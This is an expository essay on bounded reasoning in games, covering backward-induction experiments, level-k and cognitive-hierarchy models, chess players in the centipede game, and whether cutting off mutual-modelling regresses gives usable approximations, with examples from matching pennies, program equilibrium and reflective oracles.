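A bargainer may depart from backward induction because of limited lookahead, a sense of fairness, or doubts about the other person's reasoning. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) separated some of these causes by recording which amounts bargainers looked at.

Two players had up to three rounds to divide a sum of money, which was $5 in the first round, $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third. They took turns making offers. In the last round, the first player could demand almost all of the $1.25. The second player therefore had to offer $1.25 in the second round, keeping the other $1.25, so the first player needed to offer only about $1.25 at the start. To work this out, a player has to look at the third amount before deciding what the earlier ones imply.

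Most players did not look at the amounts in that order or for long enough to do the calculation, unless the experimenters had taught them how. Their average offers depended on whom they faced and what they had learned:

| Situation | Average first offer |
|---|---|
| Against another person | $2.11 |
| Against a robot known to play the backward-induction strategy | $1.84 |
| Against the robot, after instruction in backward induction | $1.22 |

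Replacing the human opponent with a robot, which removes both the wish to be fair and any doubt about how the opponent reasons, lowered offers by 27 cents. Instruction lowered them by a further 62 cents. Johnson and colleagues attribute most of the gap to limited computation and some of it to fairness. The instruction may also have hinted at what the experimenters expected, but the record of what players looked at supports the same conclusion.

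Johnson and colleagues report that when players trained to look ahead bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between $2.11 and the equilibrium offer of $1.25. An untrained opponent may reject $1.25 as unfair, so a trained player who can do the whole calculation may still have good reason to offer more.

### The guessing game

Researchers usually study steps of reasoning about others with a game that has only one move. Everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone names 0, because at any higher average somebody would do better by naming a lower number.

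Level-k models explain why people do not name 0. *Opponent-model search in games with incomplete information* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2023) describes a family of recursive models in which a player at level $k$ assumes that the opponent reasons at a lower level, and so on down to level 0. In the standard level-k version, the opponent is exactly one level lower. A level-0 player does not reason about others and names any number with equal probability, so the average is 50. A level-1 player expects that average and names 33, a level-2 player expects 33 and names 22, and a level-3 player names 15.

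It seems odd for a level-3 player to believe that everyone else is at level 2. The cognitive-hierarchy model, introduced by Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong in 2004, assumes instead that players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. Levels in the population follow a Poisson distribution with mean $\tau$, and a player at level $k$ thinks that the share of opponents at a lower level $h$ is

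$$g_k(h)=\frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)},\qquad f(h)=\frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^h}{h!}$$

Players therefore have correct beliefs about the relative proportions of the levels below their own, but believe that nobody else reasons as far as they do. With $\tau=1.5$, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The average number the others name would be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the level-2 player names 27.

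| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive-hierarchy model with $\tau=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 15 | 24 |
| Very high | close to 0 | about 22 |

In Rosemarie Nagel's experiments with the game, published in 1995, first-round guesses averaged about 37 and clustered around 33 and 22. A player who guessed the equilibrium number would have missed the winning number by about 25. Researchers who fit level-k models usually place most people at level 1 or 2, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of 1.5 steps fitted many games.

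These estimates measure what people do, which may not be the most they can do. A guess of 22 could come from a level-2 player in the first model, or from a very high-level player in the second who could continue the reasoning to 0 but knows that most others will not. Gneezy and colleagues also object that guessing games make it hard to separate a person's reasoning from their beliefs about others, and they cite evidence that experienced players adjust their level to the people they face.

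The equilibrium prediction also depends on beliefs about opponents. Li and colleagues point out that Nash equilibrium assumes players have unlimited computing power and know which equilibrium the others will choose, and call these assumptions "opponent models in disguise". A player can safely ignore them in a two-player zero-sum game, but in the guessing game, the equilibrium choice of 0 usually loses.

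### Predicting an opponent who also looks ahead

In sequential games, the two depths meet because a person who looks ahead has to decide how far the opponent looks. Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang tested this in 2002 with short games of up to three turns. The participant moved first and third, and the opponent moved second. These payoffs illustrate the kind of choice they faced:

| How the game ends | Participant's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
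|---|---|---|
| Participant stops at turn 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Opponent stops at turn 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Participant stops at turn 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 1 |

A short-sighted opponent continues at turn 2, because stopping there pays the opponent 2 and the next possible ending pays 3. The participant can then continue to the end and get 4. A more careful opponent realizes that the participant will also continue at turn 3, which would leave the opponent with 1, and so stops at turn 2. Against this opponent, the participant should stop at turn 1 and get 3, because continuing would yield only 2.

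The participant looks at the same three turns in both cases, and only the amount of thought they attribute to the opponent changes. Hedden and Zhang found that most people began by expecting a short-sighted opponent. Those who faced a careful one gradually learned to predict its moves, but not everyone did, even after many games.

A three-ply minimax search models the opponent as looking two plies ahead, but these participants started by expecting an opponent who looked only one ply ahead. On this evidence, minimax overstates how far ahead people initially expect others to look.

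### Chess players in the centipede game

Strong chess players ought to be the people most likely to follow backward induction. Two teams tested them in the centipede game with very different results. These are the payoffs in the version that Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, used:

| How the game ends | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at turn 1 | $4 | $1 |
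| Second player stops at turn 2 | $2 | $8 |
| First player stops at turn 3 | $16 | $4 |
| Second player stops at turn 4 | $8 | $32 |
| First player stops at turn 5 | $64 | $16 |
| Second player stops at turn 6 | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | $256 | $64 |

Backward induction implies that the first player in a centipede game should stop immediately. In Palacios-Huerta and Volij's *Field centipedes* (2009), 69% of chess players did so, including all 26 Grandmasters who moved first. Levitt and colleagues repeated the field experiment as closely as they could with players at two American tournaments. Only 3.9% stopped immediately, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first did.

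Levitt and colleagues also had the same people play two race games to 100, in which looking ahead is enough to win. If players may add 1 to 9 each turn, the winning totals are 10, 20, 30 and so on. In 57% of pairs, one player took the total to 10 and made no mistakes afterwards. If players may add 1 to 10, the winning totals are 1, 12, 23 and so on, and only 13% of first players started with 1 and made no mistakes afterwards. Skill at looking ahead in chess therefore transferred poorly to a game with a less obvious pattern, which weakens Palacios-Huerta and Volij's explanation that backward induction is second nature to chess experts.

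Poor lookahead does not explain the centipede results. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race game. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped at turn 1.

Continuing was also more profitable than stopping. If $p$ is the probability that the second player continues at turn 2, a first player who continues once and then stops expects $2(1-p)+16p$ dollars, which exceeds the \$4 from stopping immediately when $p>1/7$. About nine in ten second players continued, and first players who continued earned \$44.85 on average.

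A level-k model shows how many steps of reasoning about the other player someone needs in order to choose to stop immediately. Suppose level-0 players toss a coin at every turn, while higher-level players see the whole game and maximize their average payoff.

| Level | First player plans to stop at | Second player plans to stop at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | turn 6 |
| 2 | turn 5 | turn 6 |
| 3 | turn 5 | turn 4 |
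| 4 | turn 3 | turn 4 |
| 5 | turn 3 | turn 2 |
| 6 | turn 1 | turn 2 |

A first player needs six steps of level-k reasoning to stop immediately, far more than the one or two that researchers usually find. Level-k reasoning therefore predicts the low rate of immediate stopping without assuming that anyone has trouble looking ahead, but it fits the details less well. Two players at levels 1 and 2 would never stop before turn 5, yet just under 45% of games got that far. Also, 37% of second players who reached turn 6 continued and gave up a certain $64, which no level above 0 predicts. Kindness toward a generous opponent is a more natural explanation. However, Levitt and colleagues cite a study in which level-k models predicted individual behaviour in centipede games consistently well, so a different assumption about level 0 may improve the fit.

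The difference between the two experiments could come from what the players expected of each other. In the earlier field experiment, they knew that their opponents were chess players. In the later one, they probably assumed so, but the experimenters did not tell them. Palacios-Huerta and Volij also found that students in the laboratory stopped earlier when they played against chess players. Yet this explanation requires strong beliefs, because a first player who cares only about money should stop at once only if they think the probability that the second player will stop next is more than six-sevenths.

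Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating. Some agree to draws that benefit both sides or arrange in advance to split prize money. One Grandmaster said that he would stop against an enemy, but "this man is my friend." These habits could explain the high rate of cooperation in their experiment, but they would not easily explain why players from the same profession cooperated less in the earlier one. Playing several games with one partner does not seem to account for the difference either, because players who began with the centipede game stopped immediately only 1.9% of the time. No one has shown why the two groups behaved so differently.

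### Models of limited foresight

Economists have built formal models of players who can look only part of the way through a game. Like depth-limited minimax, these models have a horizon, but they make different assumptions about what happens before and after it.

In Philippe Jehiel's 1995 model, two players take turns in a game that repeats indefinitely. Each player forecasts a fixed number of coming moves and chooses the action with the best average payoff over that period. The solution is a fixed point in which these forecasts are correct, as if the players had learned from long experience, whereas a minimax searcher can be wrong even about a copy of itself. Jehiel's players do not need an evaluation function because they receive payoffs throughout the game and ignore those beyond the forecast horizon.

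Shaowei Ke's boundedly rational backward induction, published in 2019, describes one person facing a tree of decisions. The person plans perfectly for a fixed number of stages. Beyond that, they combine the possible payoffs as if their own later choices were unpredictable. Suppose that, beyond the horizon, the person will choose between payoffs of 10 and 0. Full backward induction gives this choice a value of 10, because the person will later take the 10. If they average the payoffs instead, the value is 5. The person plans again as the horizon moves forward, much as a chess program searches again each turn. But the model has no opponent, and the values at the horizon come from the real payoffs beyond it instead of a separate evaluation function.

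Jeevant Rampal's limited foresight equilibrium (2022) comes closest to describing a person playing a stranger. Players differ in how far ahead they can see and are unsure how far their opponents can see. They start with probabilities for the opponent's foresight and revise them as the game goes on, whereas a minimax searcher never revises its assumption about the opponent's depth. In Rampal's model, a player can learn from a move that the opponent is short-sighted, so a player who sees further may do best by waiting for a mistake. The model connects looking ahead with thinking about opponents, because the value of looking ahead depends on what a player believes about the opponent's foresight.

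Laboratory players usually compete for small sums in unfamiliar games, which may make them look more short-sighted than they are. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022; journal version March 2026) examines a familiar game with large prizes, using 10,071 rounds from the American television show *The Price Is Right*, going back to 1979. Three contestants take turns to spin a wheel marked from 5 to 100 in steps of 5. Each may spin once or twice, and two spins are added together. The highest total that does not exceed 100 wins a place in a final with prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars.

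The first contestant has to beat two others and, with the usual prizes, should spin again after any result below 70. Someone who forgets about the third contestant would think only about beating the second and would stop at 55 or 60. They would therefore also stop at 65 by mistake.

First contestants made nearly all of their mistakes by stopping too soon. Random errors would not be so one-sided. Another possible cause is omission bias, meaning that contestants would rather lose because someone else did better than because of their own extra spin. But that would make second contestants stop too soon as well, and their mistakes went in both directions almost equally. Limited foresight explains the difference, because a second contestant who looks only one contestant ahead has still considered everyone left to play.

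Klein Teeselink and colleagues estimate that about 41% of contestants looked only one step ahead. In their model, such a contestant treats the next stage as the end of the game, so beating the second contestant counts as winning. A depth-limited searcher would make the same mistake if its evaluation function ignored the third contestant.

As in the race game, people improved with experience. The estimated share of short-sighted decisions fell from 65% in the earliest of four periods to 18% in the latest. Contestants get little practice on the show, but they can learn by watching decades of other people's spins.

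## Whether cutting off an infinite regress gives a usable approximation

Nobody can run minimax to the end of a chess game, yet a search that stops after a few plies plays well. Full reflective reasoning, in which each player's model of the other contains a correct model of the player, is also impossible to carry out. The success of limited search in chess may suggest that a player could stop this reasoning after a few levels and keep most of the benefit. A closely related argument came up in the comments under *Embedded World-Models* (2018), a post about reasoners who are part of the world they reason about.

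### One optimum, many approximations

The post looks for a theory of rational belief for reasoners who are part of the universe they reason about. In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, which began as a comment on the post, the blogger nostalgebraist doubted that such a theory could be useful. Most theories of ideal reasoning start with a set $S$ of strategies that someone could carry out. The ideal rule $R$ is to find the best strategy in $S$, given one's observations, and follow it. But $R$ is usually not in $S$, because searching through every strategy in $S$ is not itself practical.

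nostalgebraist rejected the common description of a good practical strategy as an approximation of the ideal rule. A strong chess player makes much the same moves as someone who consults all possible chess players and weights their advice by past results, but isn't following that rule, even roughly.

Another reader offered minimax as a counterexample to the argument that a procedure adds nothing to our knowledge if nobody can run it in full. Nobody can run minimax in full for chess, but searching a limited number of moves ahead and applying a simple evaluation function at the end is a decent way to play.

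nostalgebraist replied that the same optimum can have many different series approaching it. All of them are truncations of that optimum, so this cannot explain why one works well after $N$ terms and another works badly. The difference has to come from the series. The illustration was pi, for which mathematicians have many series. *The Gregory-Leibniz Series*, a page of mathematical notes, gives

$$\pi=4\left(1-\frac13+\frac15-\frac17+\cdots\right)$$

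and also a variation that puts a smaller number into the same formula for the arctangent. The Indian mathematician Nilakantha Somayaji found another, which appears in the web notebook *an infinite series that converges quickly on pi*:

$$\pi=3+\frac{4}{2\cdot3\cdot4}-\frac{4}{4\cdot5\cdot6}+\frac{4}{6\cdot7\cdot8}-\cdots$$

| Series | First three terms add up to | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Gregory–Leibniz | 3.467 | 0.325 |
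| Arctangent variation | 3.156 | 0.015 |
| Nilakantha | 3.133 | 0.008 |

The Gregory–Leibniz series needs about 120 terms to get as close as Nilakantha's does with three.

In the earlier Nim-5 example, a two-ply search found the only winning first move, while a one-ply search with the same evaluation function chose a losing one, although both cut short the same full calculation.

This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it does not show that truncated reflective reasoning works badly.

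The success of depth-limited minimax is not evidence for or against the idea that cutting off an infinite regress gives a usable approximation. Whether it does depends on what happens at each step of the reasoning.

A third participant defended ideal theories on different grounds. A programmer who starts from the ideal and adds simplifying assumptions knows which assumptions to check when the practical method fails. Chess programmers can do this with minimax. For example, the horizon effect comes from the depth limit, so one remedy is to search forcing lines beyond it. This helps programmers diagnose a failure after it occurs, but it does not predict how good a truncation will be.

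The size of the ideal calculation does not predict whether cutting it off gives a usable approximation either. Commenting on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), a user called gjm objected to an analogy between perfect chess and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that averages over all computer programs. The objection was that perfect chess needs an absurdly large amount of computing power, while Solomonoff induction needs an infinite amount. But some infinite series for pi give a good approximation after three terms, and a truncated regress can fail completely in matching pennies, which has only four outcomes.

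### Smaller games and the same game again

David Manheim, who had written a preprint on how agents' goals go wrong when several agents interact, used poker to argue in the same thread that the regress is hard to avoid. A strategy must at least implicitly include a model of the other player, or the player cannot tell whether it will work. The model must allow for uncertainty, because a player who assumes opponents are rational will respond badly to what they actually do. It must also cover the opponent's model of the player, including the opponent's uncertainty about how the player searches for strategies.

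This claim is too strong for solved games such as nim-5, where the winning plan works against any opponent, but it is more convincing for poker, where a bet's value depends on how the opponent interprets it.

In nim-5, each step of the reasoning concerns a smaller game. The value of five matches depends on the values of four, three and two, and the reasoning ends when no matches are left. When a chess program stops searching early, it scores the positions it has reached, and those scores are usually informative about who is ahead.

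Nested models can shrink in the same way if the players take turns and see everything. M* needs at least one more ply of search for each extra model, so at most three nested models can affect the result of a four-ply search. The chain also ends without a cut-off if one player can simulate the other but not vice versa, as when a deep searcher sets a trap for a shallow one. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) explained in a news item about reflective oracles that game theorists already had formal models of such unequal contests, while games between players of similar strength were the difficult case.

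In matching pennies, the chain of reasoning is circular. To choose a side, the first player must predict what the second will show, which depends on what the second expects the first to show. This returns the first player to the original question before any part of the game has been played.

Level-k reasoning ends the regress by assuming a level-0 player. Suppose that level-0 players always show heads, and that each higher-level player plays the best response to an opponent one level below.

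| Level | Player who wants a match | Player who wants a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads |
| 1 | heads | tails |
| 2 | tails | tails |
| 3 | tails | heads |
| 4 | heads | heads |

Level 4 is the same as level 0, so the matcher's choices repeat the cycle heads, heads, tails, tails and never approach the 50–50 equilibrium. A matcher who reasons to level 1,000 shows heads, just like one who does not reason. Every level has an exploitability of 1.

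A better starting assumption does not improve the higher levels. If level-0 players show heads 51% of the time, their exploitability is only 0.02. But the best response to 51% heads is the same as the best response to 100% heads, so levels 1 and above are unchanged, and the player is least exploitable at level 0.

### How much of the starting error survives

Whether each step of reasoning shrinks the problem or returns to the same one only partly predicts whether stopping early gives a usable approximation. Pearl's board-splitting games shrink with every move, yet deeper search made decisions worse until it reached the end of the game. In the guessing game, where everyone tries to name two-thirds of the average, each level of reasoning returns to the same game, but the guesses still approach the equilibrium of 0, going from 50 at level 0 to 33, 22 and 15 at levels 1 to 3. Even if level-0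 players named 100 instead of 50, a level-10 player would name less than 2.

Cutting off the regress works in the guessing game because each level reduces an error in the starting assumption to two-thirds of its size. In matching pennies, however, a single step can turn an error of one percentage point into choosing heads with certainty.

Minimax lies between these cases because it never increases the largest error in the scores but may not reduce it. Deeper search helps mainly by reaching positions that are easier to score and by finding tactics along the way. Adding levels of mutual modelling brings no such improvement, because the level-0 assumption is still a guess about the same game. Cutting off mutual modelling therefore gives a usable approximation only if the added levels reduce the effect of that guess.

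### Noisy and averaged responses

One way to do this is to respond less sharply. Suppose a player chooses heads with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the expected gain from showing heads instead of tails, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the player responds to it. With $\lambda=0.5$ and level-0 players who always show heads, the matcher's probability of heads changes with the level as follows:

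| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads | 100% | 73% | 39% | 44% | 53% | 51% | 49% |

The cycle dies out when $\lambda$ is below 1 because, near 50–50, each level multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, small errors grow and the cycle returns.

The noise that produces this stability also reduces the matcher's winnings against an opponent who always shows heads, from 1 point per round to an average of 0.46 when $\lambda=0.5$. In less symmetrical games, noisy responses generally settle on a different mixture from the Nash equilibrium.

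Averaging avoids the second problem. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past choices. The individual choices may keep cycling, but Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game. Counterfactual regret minimization, the main tool of poker programs, also relies on averages.

During search, the Stratego program Ataraxos uses a penalty to stay close to its original strategy. The penalty also weakens the program's response, but searching without the penalty made it play far worse.

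### Stopping at random

A program that simulates its opponent can also avoid an endless loop by stopping at random. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) proposes such a program for the prisoner's dilemma. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the program cooperates at once. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. It can refer to its own code through quining, a standard technique that Fallenstein and colleagues cite to show that two programs can each have access to the other's code.

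Suppose two copies meet and $\varepsilon$ is 5%. The first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, until one run stops simulating and cooperates. Every earlier run copies that choice, so both players cooperate and earn 2. The chain contains 20 runs on average and has a 0.6% chance of exceeding 100.

With the payoffs used earlier, a player earns 1, plus 2 if the other cooperates, minus 1 for cooperating. If an opponent cooperates with probability $q$, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability $\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)q$, and the opponent's average payoff is

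$$1+2\bigl(\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)q\bigr)-q \;=\; 1+2\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)q$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2, the opponent's expected payoff rises with $q$ and reaches its maximum of 2 when the opponent always cooperates. An opponent who always defects earns only 1.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 5%. Neither player can therefore gain by replacing its copy with another program, so the two copies form a program equilibrium.

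A fixed limit on the number of simulations would be less safe than random stopping, which keeps every simulated program identical to the real one. If the program counted down from ten, the simulated opponent would face a version with nine levels left, while the real opponent would face one with ten. An opponent that reads code could cooperate with the nine-level version and defect against the ten-level one. Depth-limited minimax misjudges its own copy in the same way.

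The cooperative outcome still depends on what the program does when the chain ends. If it defected at that point, two copies would always defect. Both outcomes are consistent, and the programmer selects one by choosing the ending.

Random stopping also tames the cycle in matching pennies. Suppose each program shows heads with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise simulates the other and picks the side that beats the result. The matcher then shows heads with probability

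$$\frac{1}{1+(1-\varepsilon)^2}$$

which is 52.6% when $\varepsilon$ is 5% and 50.5% when it is 1%. The program is in effect picking a random level from the earlier table, where heads and tails appear equally often. This is partly luck. In rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes, the same method cycles evenly through the three moves and approaches a mixture of one third each, which has an exploitability of 1/3.

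A more serious limit appears when a program needs more than one simulation, for example to estimate how often the opponent shows heads. If each program that does not stop runs two simulations, the number of active programs tends to grow. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the calculation has about a 95% chance of never finishing.

### Approximating a reflective oracle

Reflective oracles may offer a more general solution, because they give consistent answers about every program that uses them. The Future of Humanity Institute expected them to be useful for studying games between agents that model each other, because a program can approximate their answers.

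But the approximation doesn't show how accurate it is. In Nilakantha's series for pi, by contrast, the terms alternate in sign and shrink, so the error is always smaller than the next term. After three terms, the sum is 3.133 and the next term is about 0.012, so the sum is within 0.012 of pi.

No program can give a comparable guarantee for all of a reflective oracle's answers. If a program could calculate how long each answer takes to come within a chosen distance of its final value, it could run for that long and output the answer to that accuracy. The oracle would then be computable, which it is not.

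An opponent might calculate for a billion steps before choosing a side. Until the approximation has run the opponent's program that far, it may have no information about the choice, and its current guess could be wrong. A depth-limited chess program can also misjudge what lies beyond its limit, but its evaluation function at least uses the position on the board.
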